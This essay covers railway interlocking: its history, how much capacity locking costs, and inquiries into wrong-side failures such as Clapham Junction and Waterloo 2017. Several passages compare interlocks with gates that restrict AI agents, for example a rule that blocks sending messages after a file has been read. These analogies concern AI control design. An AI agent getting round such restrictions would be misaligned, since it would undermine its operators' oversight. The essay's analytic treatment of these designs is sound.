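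The government first required companies to report on interlocking, though they could still leave junctions without it. The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, required every company to report each February how many of its junctions, sidings, crossovers and crossings met the inspectors' interlocking requirements and how many did not. The penalty for failing to report was up to £5 a day.

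Byles dates the general adoption of interlocking on main lines to about 1870, and its universal use to some time after 1889. In June 1889, an excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh in Ireland. The crew divided it, and the rear carriages rolled back down into a following train. The collision killed 78 people and injured 260.

Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act that summer. Hansard records that the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, had to withdraw an earlier version, mainly because of opposition to its clauses on wagon couplings. The Act, as quoted in Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889*, empowered the Board of Trade to order any company to adopt block working, interlocking and continuous brakes on its passenger lines. Continuous brakes act on the whole train, not just the engine and a few vans.

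The Armagh collision led to compulsory interlocking, but it is not evidence that interlocking works, because the official report did not blame the points or the signals. The report, which Hicks Beach read out at the second reading according to Hansard, concluded that automatic brakes would in all probability have prevented the collision and that block working would have made it much less serious. Hansard also records that the minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords called the clause on brakes the most important.

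The Board of Trade's orders were needed. At the end of 1890, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, on whose line the Armagh accident happened, had met the interlocking requirements in only 125 of 473 cases (26%). According to Hansard for 1891, the Board had given the company 18 months to complete its interlocking, block working and brakes, and had authorised it to raise £60,220 to pay for them.

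### Cannon Street

Tyler's favourite example was Cannon Street station in London, where two men in a gallery above the tracks worked nearly 70 levers controlling every set of points and every signal in the approaches. The station handled 652 trains on an ordinary winter day in 1870, including more than 130 in three hours of the morning and about as many in the evening. At the busiest times there was a train about every 83 seconds, and many crossed one another's paths. Tyler wrote that without interlocking the signalmen "could not carry on their duties for one hour without accident".

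Adams compared the station with Boston, where yard workers still walked or rode from one set of points to the next and shifted each by hand.

| Place | Day | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon Street, one station | Ordinary day, 1870 | 652 |
| Cannon Street, one station | Exceptional day | 1,111 |
| Boston, all eight stations | Average day, 1869 | 385 |
| Boston, all eight stations | Exceptional day, June 1875 | 641 |

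Railway interlocking provides the best early evidence that a restriction can increase what a system is able to do. Central control let two men do work that many pointsmen could not have coordinated, but it also let one man's mistake send two trains towards the same track. Once interlocking made that mistake impossible, the railway could use the speed that central control offered. The locking also ruled out few useful settings. Seventy levers with two positions each have about 10²¹ combinations, of which the engineer John Wolfe Barry counted 808 as safe at Cannon Street, and the railway had no use for the rest. A gate that restricts an AI agent to pre-approved actions could have a similar effect if it allowed the operator to stop approving every action by hand.

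The figures have limits, however. Tyler was giving an expert opinion about what would have happened without the frame, not comparing the station before and after. Boston's stations carried fewer trains partly because the city didn't need more and land was cheap, as Adams said. Interlocking was also only one of the differences between the two cities' methods. Locking can also reduce the number of trains a station handles, because holding points for an approaching train takes time, and modern capacity calculations measure that reduction. Cannon Street does show that a fully interlocked station could carry extremely dense traffic.

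Block working had a similar history. Byles writes that railway officials feared it would slow traffic, and with long sections it did cause delays. When companies divided their lines into shorter sections, they could run more trains than before.

### Crossings in Britain and the United States

Adams gives accident figures for places where one railway crosses another on the level. State law or company rules generally required American trains to stop before such a crossing, yet 104 collisions were reported at these crossings in the six years from 1873 to 1878. Britain, which relied on interlocked signals, reported nine such accidents in the nine years from 1870 to 1878, and none in 1877 or 1878.

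That is about 17 a year against one, but the United States had four to five times as many miles of railway, which by itself reduces the difference to roughly fourfold. The number of crossings matters more than the number of miles, and Americans built crossings freely, while British inspectors pressed companies to carry one line over the other on a bridge. Some of the British advantage therefore came from avoiding crossings rather than interlocking them. Two other differences would increase the British advantage. British crossings probably saw more trains each, and the American total is more likely to be incomplete because American companies had no national duty to report accidents.

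The comparison does show that the stopping rule was not enough. Like an instruction in an agent's prompt, it worked only if each driver obeyed it every time. It also delayed every train, even when nothing was coming on the other line, whereas an interlocking stops a train only when the crossing isn't free. Adams pointed to a junction on New York's elevated railway at 53rd Street, where interlocked signals let trains cross at about 20 miles an hour all day without stopping. He proposed that states requiring the stop waive it at interlocked crossings and drawbridges, which would have given companies a reason to pay for the equipment.

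### Accidents by cause

Total accident figures are a poor test of interlocking because much else was changing at the same time. The minister's figures in the 1873 debate put passenger deaths at one for every 4.5 million passengers carried in 1850 and one for every 19 million in 1872. But Bury's totals for 1872 to 1875 give about one death per 12 million journeys. The presence or absence of a few bad accidents could change the rate considerably.

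The causes of accidents are more informative about the effect of interlocking than the totals are. Better brakes should reduce collisions of every kind, and stronger rails should reduce derailments on plain track. Interlocking should specifically reduce accidents in which the signals did not match the points or two signals allowed conflicting movements. Selwin-Ibbetson gave Parliament the inspectors' findings for three years.

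| Year | Train accidents investigated | Blamed on lack of interlocking | On lack of block working | On too little brake power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 122 | 60 | 43 | 10 |
| 1871 | 159 | 53 | 32 | 6 |
| 1872 | 221 | 42 | 55 | 13 |

The share of accidents blamed on a lack of interlocking fell from 49% to 19% while companies were installing it. The inspectors had recommended interlocking for years and may have been quick to blame its absence, but that bias would not explain a fall. Better reporting, which the minister said accounted for the jump in accidents in 1872, would not explain it either, because more complete returns should have raised the number in every column.

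Such accidents seem to have become rare by 1888. When Hicks Beach introduced the 1889 Bill, he read out extracts from the report on the previous year's accidents, including 16 accidents at sidings and eight head-on collisions. The extracts attributed only one accident to a lack of proper interlocking. He read only a selection, but he was arguing for a power to compel interlocking, so he had good reason to include any others.

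Another of Selwin-Ibbetson's comparisons is much weaker. Six large companies that had been slow to adopt block working and interlocking had 62 collisions in 1870 on about 6,200 miles, while five companies that had largely adopted block working had three on about 1,600 miles. The first group had about five times as many collisions per mile, but he had chosen it partly because its companies had the most accidents. The comparison also can't separate the effect of interlocking from that of block working. Another member, Goldsmid, called the figures "exceedingly misleading". He added that Tyler was a director of the Grand Trunk Railway of Canada, where the recommended system was unknown.

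The accidents that interlocking could prevent were a small part of the danger on railways. In his report on a collision at Kirtlebridge in Scotland, Tyler listed the 26 worst accidents since 1867 that interlocking would have prevented. They killed 18 people and injured 403. Railway accidents of all kinds killed 404 people in 1871 alone, many of them staff at work on the line.

### Accidents that interlocking could not prevent

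The records indicate that a complete interlocking frame in good order nearly eliminated accidents caused by a signalman clearing conflicting signals or clearing a signal over wrongly set points. It did not prevent rear-end collisions between stations, which block working was meant to prevent, and it could not stop a runaway like the one at Armagh.

Interlocking could not protect points outside the system. Near Wollaston in Massachusetts, one company had installed automatic signals but had not connected them to a siding called the Foundry switch. A careless train crew left the points open, and the resulting accident killed or injured about fifty people and cost the company more than $300,000. Some railways created such gaps on purpose. Rapier complained that staff took locks out of the frame for races and fairs, and he wanted this "not only prohibited but prevented".

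Mistakes by drivers remained the main danger. Rapier wrote that interlocking guarded against mistakes by the people who worked the points and signals, but that the only safeguard against mistakes by those in charge of trains was block working with signals that drivers could see well in advance. Careful drivers sometimes pass a red signal, so Adams went too far when he claimed that accidents at an interlocked junction could happen only through intent or wilful carelessness.

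A designer could still make a driver's mistake less dangerous. Barry described a junction where a double-track branch leaves a double-track main line. One set of points directs outbound trains to the main line or the branch, and another brings inbound trains from both onto one track. The two sets of points and four signals can be set in 64 combinations, of which Barry counted 13 as safe.

Together, the points can be set in four ways. In three of these, the outbound and inbound paths don't cross, so the signalman can safely clear both signals, either one or neither, giving 12 combinations. In the fourth, an outbound main-line train would cross the path of an inbound train from the branch. If every driver obeyed the signals, it would still be safe to clear either one alone or neither, which would bring the total to 15. Barry's total of 13 allows only one combination in the fourth setting, with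 every signal at danger.

Under that stricter rule, the signalman must set the outbound points towards the branch before he can clear the signal for an inbound branch train. If an outbound driver then runs past his own signal, his train goes down the branch instead of into the other train's path.

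## Capacity calculations: what locking costs in trains per hour

Engineers can calculate how many more trains Cannon Street could have handled if the locks had held less track for less time, which the station's traffic figures don't show. They work out how long each train keeps a piece of track to itself and count how many of these periods fit into an hour.

Pachl calls this period the blocking time. It begins at the last moment when the signal can clear without making an approaching driver brake, and ends when the interlocking could clear a signal for another train over the same track. It is usually much longer than the time the train spends on that track. A driver who sees a warning signal must start slowing down for the red signal ahead. To avoid that delay, the interlocking has to reserve the track beyond the next signal before the train reaches the warning signal.

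### Routes, timers and overlaps

The more track the interlocking frees at once, the more route locking adds to the blocking time. With complete release, a train must clear every set of points in the route and reach the track beyond before the interlocking frees any of them. Sectional release removes that wait but needs a separate train detector for each section. Pachl describes a safeguard called sequence locking, under which a section can't become free until the section before it has. A single detector that wrongly reads "clear" therefore can't free points ahead of the train.

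Approach locking normally reduces capacity only when the signaller changes plan. ARTC's *Common Signal Design Principles* (2015), a standard of the Australian Rail Track Corporation, sets the usual wait at 240 seconds after a main signal goes back to danger. Some low-speed signals need only 60 seconds, and some in freight yards need 30. If no train is approaching, the route can become free immediately. The timer is long because the interlocking doesn't detect how fast the train is going or whether it has stopped. If the train stops after 50 seconds, the junction stays locked for another 190 seconds even though nothing is moving towards it.

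An overlap is a length of track beyond a red signal that must be empty before a train may approach that signal. It protects against a driver braking slightly too late or a train sliding on wet rails. RSSB's *Overlaps* (1963), a British standard, required 200 yards for signals with three indications and 300 yards for those with four, adjusted for gradient. ARTC's minimum is 100 m for low-speed movements, 200 m for ordinary main signals and 300 m where trains may exceed 80 km/h, plus 100 m on steep downhill gradients.

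A 200 m overlap adds ten seconds to the gap behind a train travelling at 20 metres per second, because the train has to clear the overlap as well as the section. The effect can be worse at a station, where the overlap may extend over points that other trains need. The interlocking then has to lock out those trains to protect track that the first train will probably never reach.

Under ARTC's rules, heavy traffic can justify either a longer or a shorter overlap. If trains run less than ten minutes apart, the rules add 100 m to the overlap for more protection. But if the normal overlap prevents trains from running close enough together, designers should consider shortening it, taking account of factors such as speed and braking.

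### Thirty or forty trains an hour

Suppose a 200 m train travels at a steady 20 metres per second over a 1,000 m route. The route includes a set of points that other trains also need, in a section that ends 400 m after the signal at the start of the route. The rear of the train clears the whole route once the front has travelled 1,200 m, which takes 60 seconds. It clears the section containing the points after 600 m, which takes 30 seconds.

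Each train also needs 60 seconds for everything else, which in this example includes ARTC's normal minimum of eight seconds for the driver to see the warning signal.

| Time per train | Whole route freed at the end | Points freed after the train passes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and freeing the route | 12 s | 12 s |
| Seeing the warning signal | 8 s | 8 s |
| Running 800 m from the warning to the signal | 40 s | 40 s |
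| Running until the points are free | 60 s | 30 s |
| Total | 120 s | 90 s |
| Trains per hour | 30 | 40 |

Sectional release raises capacity by a third and protects the points as well as complete release does, because both keep the points locked at least until the last axle has left their section. Complete release then holds them for another 30 seconds, which adds no protection at the points because the train has already cleared them.

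Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file is coarse in the same way. The equivalent of sectional release for an AI agent would be a gate that reliably tracked which data each message contained.

The figure of 40 applies when each train takes a different path from the previous one after the points. A train that follows another over the whole 1,000 m still has to wait for the full route to clear. If half the trains followed the previous one over the whole route, the average gap would be 105 seconds and the junction would handle about 34 trains an hour.

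The example also ignores overlaps, station stops and differences in speed. Most importantly, it leaves no slack, so one late train would delay all those behind it. If the railway used only 75% of each hour, the totals would fall to about 22 and 30.

### Studies of real lines

For a real timetable, engineers use the UIC 406 method, named after a leaflet from the International Union of Railways (UIC). They draw every train's blocking times on a chart of time against distance, then push the trains together until the blocking times touch. The share of the hour that the compressed timetable fills is called the infrastructure occupation. For lines with both fast and slow trains, UIC recommends an occupation of at most 75%, which leaves time to recover from delays.

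Jansen, Quaglietta and colleagues applied this method in *ETCS Hybrid Level 3* (2019) to the 48 km line between Utrecht and Den Bosch in the Netherlands. They simulated the 2019 timetable, with six intercity trains, six local trains and two freight trains an hour, under five kinds of signalling. ETCS, the European Train Control System, shows drivers on a screen how far and how fast they may go, and brakes the train if they exceed the limit. At Level 2 it sends these instructions by radio but still relies on trackside detectors to locate trains.

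In the hybrid version of Level 3, trains also report their own position and confirm that they have not lost any carriages. Software can then divide each physical section into shorter virtual ones and free them one by one without extra detectors on the ground.

| Signalling, same 14 trains | Occupation | Minutes in each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Dutch signals | 84.0% | 50.4 |
| ETCS Level 2, existing sections | 74.3% | 44.6 |
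| Hybrid Level 3, sections of about 500 m | 70.4% | 42.2 |
| Hybrid Level 3, sections down to 100 m | 66.7% | 40.0 |
| The same, with fewer trackside detectors | 71.7% | 43.0 |

The best version frees more than ten minutes an hour. If occupation rose in proportion to the number of trains, the 75% limit would allow between 12 and 13 trains an hour with the old signals and between 15 and 16 with the shortest sections, about a quarter more.

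More than half of the improvement came from Level 2, which kept the existing sections and detectors. The old signals make every train begin braking at a fixed place, while ETCS calculates the braking distance each train needs. ETCS is also stricter, since the old equipment can enforce only five speeds and doesn't fully supervise braking. On this line, tighter control of the driver went together with more capacity because ETCS uses the same information for both.

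The last row shows the effect of poorer detection. Some trains, especially freight trains, can't confirm that they are complete, so they free track only when a trackside detector registers that they have left. Removing most of those detectors therefore raises occupation by five percentage points, although it also leaves less equipment to maintain and fewer faults to delay trains.

These results come from a simulation of a day without disruption. When Jansen and colleagues varied their assumptions about the brakes of passenger trains, occupation changed by at most half a percentage point. But a simulation can't establish how well trains will report their positions in service. Europe's Rail's *D37.3 Requirements specification to FA1 WP8 9* (2025) still found significant gaps in knowledge of how the hybrid system performs in real conditions.

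Large stations seem to gain less from most of these changes. UIC's *Influence of the European Train Control System ETCS on the capacity* (2010) examined Munich, where trains reverse at the end of the tracks, and Bern, where they can run through. It compared twelve configurations of ETCS, using a simple one in which trains receive instructions only at fixed places as the baseline. Eleven of the twelve allowed between 96% and 106% as many trains as the baseline. The other allowed 131% and appears to be full Level 3, for which UIC reports a notable increase.

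Full Level 3 uses moving block, which has no fixed sections and clears the track continuously behind each train. UIC found that complicated track layouts limited the advantage of moving block, and noted that engineers had already optimised both stations under the old signalling.

Pachl thinks people often overrate moving block. It removes only the time a train spends running through a fixed section, not the time for braking or for clearing the train's own length. He expects a moderate capacity gain over short fixed sections where all trains run at similar speeds, and almost none where speeds differ or trains share a single track. This is compatible with UIC's result, because long existing sections leave more time to save than short ones. The Dutch study suggests short virtual sections can provide much of the benefit without moving block.

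### Exceptions for busy places

Some locks would block movements that railways need every day. A station may have to put two short trains at one long platform, or couple them together, but a normal route requires empty track ahead. Permissive working lets a second train enter the occupied platform at low speed.

Under ARTC's rules, such a movement uses a subsidiary signal below the main one. The interlocking still checks the points, locks out conflicting routes and applies approach locking, but it no longer checks that the track is empty, so the driver is responsible for stopping short of the other train. Low speed limits the harm if the driver fails, since a train at 25 km/h has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h. Unlike a release that turns off the whole lock, this exception removes only the check for an empty track.

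Many railways also allow permissive working between stations, mainly to keep traffic moving when equipment fails. After stopping at a red automatic signal, a driver may continue slowly enough to stop short of anything on the line. Otherwise an operator would have to confirm that each previous train had left the section, which Pachl says greatly reduces capacity. This permission covers only automatic signals, which protect no points, so a red signal that protects points still requires an absolute stop.

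Even this limited exception can create a new hazard. If a signal fails to return to red behind a slow train, the next driver, who is also proceeding on sight, may see a clear signal and accelerate into an occupied section. Where signals are not reliable enough to rule this out, drivers must ignore the first clear signal and continue slowly through another section.

Designers have made overlaps more flexible too. A swinging overlap can move from one track to another while a train approaches, which frees the first track for another train while each train keeps a full safety margin. Shared overlaps let two trains approach red signals whose overlaps cover some of the same track. Pachl explains that railways consider this safe because they don't expect both drivers to overrun at once.

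ARTC has another arrangement for passing loops, where trains in opposite directions meet on a single-track line. A train approaching the second signal in the loop crosses a 100 m timing section. If its crossing time shows that it has slowed to 25 km/h, the interlocking accepts an overlap of 100 m instead of 300 m and lets the train move further into the loop. The shorter overlap is acceptable because the timing has ruled out the higher speeds that require the longer one.

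The standards reflect pressure to shorten the wait for approach locking. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1979) made the waiting time depend on the distance between signals, and RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1988) reduced it for major stations and critical junctions. A shorter wait may be just as safe if trains approach slowly there, but it leaves less time to spare if a train approaches faster.

Sydney's engineers faced this pressure after they simplified their interlockings. According to Transport for NSW, the new design no longer released a main signal's approach locking as soon as the train had passed. If a second train was close behind, it could keep the route locked until a 120-second timer expired, which had a major effect on junctions. In the example above, another train needs less than 120 seconds.

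In 2005 the engineers proposed freeing the route when two track sections beyond the signal showed the pattern of a passing train: the nearer section occupied alone, then both, then the farther one alone. This brought back some risk, because a track circuit can't distinguish a train from a fault. An older design had used three sections, which made it practically impossible for one fault to release the route by mistake. The engineers considered three versions with two sections and preferred the one that checked the order most strictly. They found no steady fault that could defeat it, but an intermittent fault affecting both sections still could.

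### The bill for positive train control

Locks also cost money. In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in California and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded by requiring positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system extends restriction from the signaller to the driver by braking a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a stop signal, go too fast, enter a work zone without permission or run through points in the wrong position.

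In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated the cost over 20 years at $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, depending on the discount rate. It estimated the safety benefits at $440 million to $674 million, so railroads would spend about $20 for every dollar of harm avoided. Most railroads added the equipment to their existing signals and kept the same sections, so they paid for stricter control without getting the closer train spacing that the Dutch study found.

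The original deadline was the end of 2015. As it approached, many railroads were not ready, and some warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. The railroads finished at the end of 2020, twelve years after the law. Pressure against the restriction had delayed it, and the old danger remained on unfinished lines in the meantime.

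### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Better information could reduce the delay at the example junction much further. Suppose the interlocking always had data on each train's position and braking ability, and the train needed 400 m to stop. The interlocking would have to lock the points when the train was 400 m away and hold them until the last axle had left. If the points' section was 40 m long, the front of the train would travel 640 m while the points were locked, which would take 32 seconds. Moving and locking the points for the next train might take another eight seconds.

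That makes 40 seconds per train, compared with 120 under complete release and 90 under sectional release. Even without an interlocking, a careful signaller would have to leave the points alone for those 40 seconds, because the train could no longer stop before reaching them. The lock therefore does not reduce the number of trains per hour in this example. Two-thirds of the original 120 seconds come from coarse detection, fixed signals and the time drivers need to read them.

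The avoidable share is smaller on a real line. In the Dutch study, the shortest sections reduced the occupied time by about a fifth. Much of the rest is due to trains' different speeds and long braking distances, which better locking cannot change.

Restriction does reduce capacity through overlaps, which reserve track that a perfectly driven train would never use. Overlaps can be shorter where train speed is measured, as at ARTC's loops, but even moving block keeps a safety distance behind each train.

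## Accident inquiries: fail-safe signalling that showed a false clear

The capacity calculations assume that a signal shows clear only when the interlocking permits it. At Clapham Junction in south-west London, rush-hour trains ran less than two minutes apart on that assumption. A false clear gives a driver no reason to slow down, so at that spacing it can quickly lead to a collision. Inquiries into these failures describe how the protection was lost and why the checks didn't catch the fault.

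### Danger as the normal position

On 21 January 1876, during a heavy snowstorm, a signalman at Holme on the Great Northern Railway's main line tried to set his signals to danger to stop a coal train. The signals still showed clear, so the train kept going, and he reported that it had disobeyed them. The company normally left its signals at clear and set them to danger only when there was something to protect. The signalman cleared a signal by pulling a wire that drew the arm down, and returned it to danger by slackening the wire so that a counterweight lifted the arm. That evening the snow and ice on the arms and wires were too heavy for the counterweights to lift.

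An express from Scotland followed a coal train past a series of false clear signals and ran into it at Abbots Ripton, where the coal train was backing into a siding. A second express then hit the wreckage. The accident killed 13 people and injured about 60 (Pullin 2026, *Abbots Ripton*).

The interlocking at Abbots Ripton worked. It required the signal lever to be at danger while the siding points were open, and the lever was at danger. But the locking acted on the levers, and no instrument in the signal box showed whether the signal arms had moved with them, though in good weather the signalman could check by looking out of the window.

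The official inquiry recommended keeping signals normally at danger and giving signalmen an indication when one failed to respond. A signal stuck at clear looks the same as a working one until a train needs to be stopped, whereas one stuck at danger stops a train, so somebody soon investigates. Railways later changed the light for "clear" from white to green because a lamp with a broken red lens had shown white, falsely indicating clear.

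### The track circuit and the relay

The track circuit applies the same principle to train detection. Insulated joints divide the rails into sections. At one end of a section, a power supply feeds current into one rail. The current flows along it to the far end, through the coil of a relay, and back along the other rail.

A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) describes the relays at Clapham Junction as slightly larger than a car battery, with glass sides so that staff could see the contacts. While current flows through the magnet's coil, the magnet holds the contacts together, completing a separate circuit that allows the signal to show a proceed light.

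When a train's axles short-circuit the rails, the relay coil loses its current, the contacts open, and the signal turns red. A broken rail or a dead power supply normally has the same effect. The signal can show clear only when electricity flows through every contact in the chain, and the most common faults cut off that electricity.

This design is weak against faults that add electricity. A stray wire touching the circuit can supply current that should have been cut off, which engineers call a false feed. One defence is double switching, in which the relay contacts interrupt both the supply wire and the return wire. Two stray wires then have to touch the circuit in the right places to clear the signal falsely.

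Computers need another form of protection, because a faulty processor can produce a permissive output as easily as a restrictive one. Solid State Interlocking, which British Rail introduced in the mid-1980s, has three processors that run the same program on the same inputs. It acts only on a result that at least two of them produce. If one disagrees, the system disconnects it and continues with the other two. If those two then disagree, the system shuts down and the signals go to red.

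Voting of this kind protects against a random fault in one processor but not against a mistake in the program or the station data, because all three processors would produce the same wrong answer.

### Figures from before Clapham

After the Clapham accident, British Rail's director of signal engineering analysed the reports of wrong-side failures around Waterloo station from June 1985 to December 1988. Hidden's report reproduces the results.

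| Finding | Reports |
|---|---|
| Missing or imperfect lights, including failed lamps | 67 |
| Equipment working correctly, or failure wrongly classified | 20 |
| Other faults without serious implications | 10 |
| Too little information to classify | 6 |
| Relevant to the Clapham accident | 3 |
| Total | 106 |

A signal with a dead lamp counts as a wrong-side failure because it doesn't show red when it should, but British Rail's rules required drivers to treat a missing or imperfect light as a stop signal. The analysis suggests that dangerous false clears were a small share of wrong-side reports. However, British Rail was judging its own equipment while under investigation. It also counted no right-side failures, so the figures don't show how much more common those were.

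Another of its lists has 16 entries on wrong-side failures around the country that staff or contractors had caused and inadequate checking or testing had missed. In six of them, the installers had left a track circuit out of the controls. Signallers or drivers found six of the faults by noticing odd lights or indications. None of the entries records an injury, although the list includes a side-on collision and two derailments. British Rail therefore had several warnings that alterations could disable its signalling without anyone noticing at the time.

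### Clapham Junction, 1988

Most of the signal wiring around Waterloo dated from about 1936, and British Rail was replacing it. On Sunday 27 November 1988, a senior technician connected the circuits for a new signal on the line through Clapham Junction. The signal was meant to show clear only if two track circuits beyond it, DL and DM, were both empty.

In the old wiring, a single wire ran directly from DM's relay to a fuse. The new circuit had to pass through DL's relay as well, so the technician needed to remove the old wire at both ends. He disconnected it from the relay and pushed it aside, but he didn't cut it back or secure it, and he left the other end attached to the fuse.

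The loose end caused no trouble for two weeks. On Sunday 11 December, the same technician replaced the relay next to DM's as part of an unrelated job. The work disturbed the old wire, and its bare end moved back against its former terminal. Current could now reach the signal without going through DL's relay.

| DL | DM | Signal as designed | Signal with the stray wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Proceed | Proceed |
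| Occupied | Empty | Red | Proceed |
| Empty | Occupied | Red | Red |
| Occupied | Occupied | Red | Red |

The wire changed the result in only one of the four cases. The signal still turned red behind each train, but not until the train reached DM. Early the next morning, trains ran far enough apart that this did not matter. Traffic then increased, with 12 trains due in the half-hour before 08:10.

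Several drivers saw the signal before the faulty one change from green to yellow as they approached. They assumed the signalman had changed their route. A witness on driver training first told the inquiry that the drivers should have reported the change, but later accepted that their explanation was reasonable. Like the signalman at Holme, they attributed a signal failure to an ordinary cause.

The driver of a train from Basingstoke saw the faulty signal turn red ahead of him and stopped at the next one to telephone the signalman. He trusted the signal behind him to protect his train, but it was showing a proceed light. A train from Poole came round the curve, hit the back of his train and then struck an empty train on the next track. The accident killed 35 people and injured 484, 69 of them seriously.

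Automatic train protection brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal, so it depends on the signals being right. The rail regulator's *Signalling system evolution and historical context* notes that it would not have prevented the Clapham collision, although the collision increased interest in such systems.

### How the wire got through the checks

When the technician finished on 27 November, the loose end was not touching its old terminal, so a test of all four cases in the table could have given the correct result each time. A wire count, which compares the number of wires at each terminal with the number on the drawing, could reliably have found the mistake. After the accident, staff found two wires at the fuse where the drawing showed one.

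Hidden called testing "the last defence". The inquiry found that the testing fell short of British Rail's standards and that staff lacked full documentation, according to *Collision at London Waterloo and loss of corporate memory* (2019) by Tickner, an inspector at the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

The technician had also changed part of the job because he thought there was too little room for the additional relays. The design office agreed to his alternative but didn't issue a new drawing, and he kept the details of the extra connections in his notebook. As a result, the official drawings, which any later check would rely on, no longer matched the equipment, although this change did not create the stray wire.

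He told the inquiry that he was basically working on his own that day. Two earlier jobs had gone badly and the morning's work had taken twice as long as he expected, but he denied that tiredness or pressure had caused his mistakes. He had 16 years' experience, and his colleagues and superiors thought highly of him. Experience does little to stop someone leaving a wire in place, because the installation works whether or not the wire is removed.

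### Waterloo, 2017

Nearly 29 years later, engineers at Waterloo were lengthening platforms and altering the signalling as part of a project to increase capacity by about 30%. They had closed platforms 1 to 10 for most of August 2017 while trains continued to use the others. They tested the new circuits with a desk that simulated points and the signals confirming their position. The desk had 664 wires connecting it to the operational railway.

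The designers had based the desk on the circuits as they were before the work began. The interlocking then changed, and the desk could no longer simulate points 1524 correctly. A tester requested the drawings. While he waited for them, he devised a solution that used extra wiring at another set of points, 1514. The new wires supplied a false indication of the position of points 1524, and the desk worked again.

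The tester missed an important difference between the two locations. Points 1514 would stay inside the closed area, and a log entry required staff to remove the extra wiring before the railway reopened there. Points 1524 would return to use much sooner, but the log had no such entry for their wiring.

Early on 15 August, the interlocking gave a green signal to a passenger train leaving platform 11. Points 1524 were halfway between their two positions and sent the train to the left, where it hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. According to RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018), nobody was injured, but both trains were damaged and disruption lasted until the middle of the next day.

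The interlocking still required proof of the points' position before a signal could clear, but the extra wiring supplied that proof falsely. Five other measures should have revealed the wiring or made it harmless.

| Measure | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Interlocking drawings | They didn't show the test desk's wiring |
| Wire count | The checking sheets omitted the desk's wires, so extra wires at a terminal were not suspicious |
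| Test log | The tester made no entry, as on earlier projects where he had installed similar wiring |
| Independent testing | The tester devised the wiring himself, and nobody tested it against a design |
| Securing points 1524 by hand | The tester in charge assumed that other staff would do it, and nobody checked |

The last measure was the most valuable because it didn't depend on the wiring. If staff had disconnected the points and secured them in the correct position, the indication would have matched the position of the points. The project had identified this risk and included the precaution in its test plan, but the plan didn't require staff to take it before the signal could clear.

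Tickner found no evidence that fatigue affected the team or that contract pressure led to corner-cutting. Testers and installers described the work in the relay room as steady. A better explanation for the accident than haste is that the project treated the desk as temporary equipment and kept it out of the records, even though it was connected to circuits that controlled passenger trains.

At Balasore in India on 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express also had a green signal for the main line, but the points directed it into a loop where a goods train was standing. The collision killed more than 290 people. India's Commissioner of Railway Safety attributed it to errors in earlier alterations to the signalling circuits and in work to replace an electric barrier at a level crossing. The harm was far greater than at Waterloo largely because of speed and what followed the first impact, so a wiring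 mistake can be just as serious when its consequences happen to be mild.

### Smaller jobs

Work much simpler than resignalling a major station has also defeated interlockings. At Cardiff East Junction in December 2016, the drawings for one stage of a project omitted some of the old equipment that staff had to take out of use. After the line reopened, a passenger train was signalled over points that nobody had secured.

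No single document at Cardiff listed all the points that needed securing. The tester in charge signed a form recording that the points had been checked and were locked, but had only a construction manager's assurance of this. The project engineer had relieved the tester of the duty to check them and had not given it to anyone else.

At Dalwhinnie in Scotland, maintenance staff replaced a point machine, the motor unit that moves a set of points. The new machine had electrical connections that allowed its use in different settings, and staff should have altered them for this location. Nobody identified this need during planning, and the checks for a like-for-like replacement didn't reveal the difference. The final testing was interrupted and never completed. Nine months later, in April 2021, a train derailed there.

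The term "like-for-like" was part of the problem. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) explains that like-for-like replacements follow a simpler procedure than resignalling so that staff can do them quickly. This procedure is reasonable if the parts are identical, but staff have to establish that before they can safely use it.

At Wingfield in Derbyshire, workers disconnected a signal in October 2022 so that a machine could clean the stones under the track. They reconnected it with a fault that made it show its red and yellow lights incorrectly. The next morning two trains entered the same section. At about 07:02, according to RAIB's *Report 11/2023* (2023), one of the drivers unexpectedly came upon a red signal. Network Rail's *Multiple trains in a signal section* (2022) attributes the incident to a failure to carry out the required maintenance testing.

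Restoring an old arrangement can be dangerous too. Network Rail (2019) describes a project in which staff had trouble with new electronic equipment and put the old wiring back. They made a mistake in the restored wiring and discovered it only 11 days later. They had worked without clear drawings or labels, and some useful diagrams had already been removed from the site. Testers had made assumptions about what others were testing, and installation and testing were no longer kept separate. Network Rail (2019) advises staff to apply the full procedures even when returning a system to its original state.

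### Speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 2017

The signalling on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales sends instructions to trains by radio, including temporary speed restrictions that protect trains and road users where track or equipment needs extra care. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without receiving these restrictions. One approached a level crossing much too fast to give people on the crossing enough warning.

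The signalling computer had restarted automatically and failed to load the restrictions, but the signallers' display showed them as loaded. RAIB found a single point of failure that affected both the loading of the data and the display that staff used to check it. Such a display is a useful check only if a fault that stops the data from loading can't also make the display wrong.

The case also shows how a computer can lose the fail-safe quality of the track circuit, which treats missing current as a sign of a train. On the Cambrian line, when speed restrictions failed to load, the system acted as if none existed, so trains could run at the normal speed. It would have been safer if it had held trains after a restart until it had confirmed that the list of restrictions was complete. An empty list can be correct, so the computer would need a separate way to distinguish it from a list that had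 failed to load.

Network Rail and an independent safety assessor both reviewed the safety case, but neither noticed that the design documents did not define how the system would ensure the displayed data was correct. The safety case drew on documents from another project that was still under development. That project's team later corrected the weakness, but nobody made the same correction on the Cambrian line or told its reviewers about it.

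Wrong data can weaken a restriction even when the equipment has no fault. *Signalling system evolution and historical context* gives the example of automatic train protection, which needs accurate information about each train's brakes. If staff enter too little braking power, the system brakes too early, which is safe but wastes capacity, but if they enter too much, it can't reliably stop the train in time.

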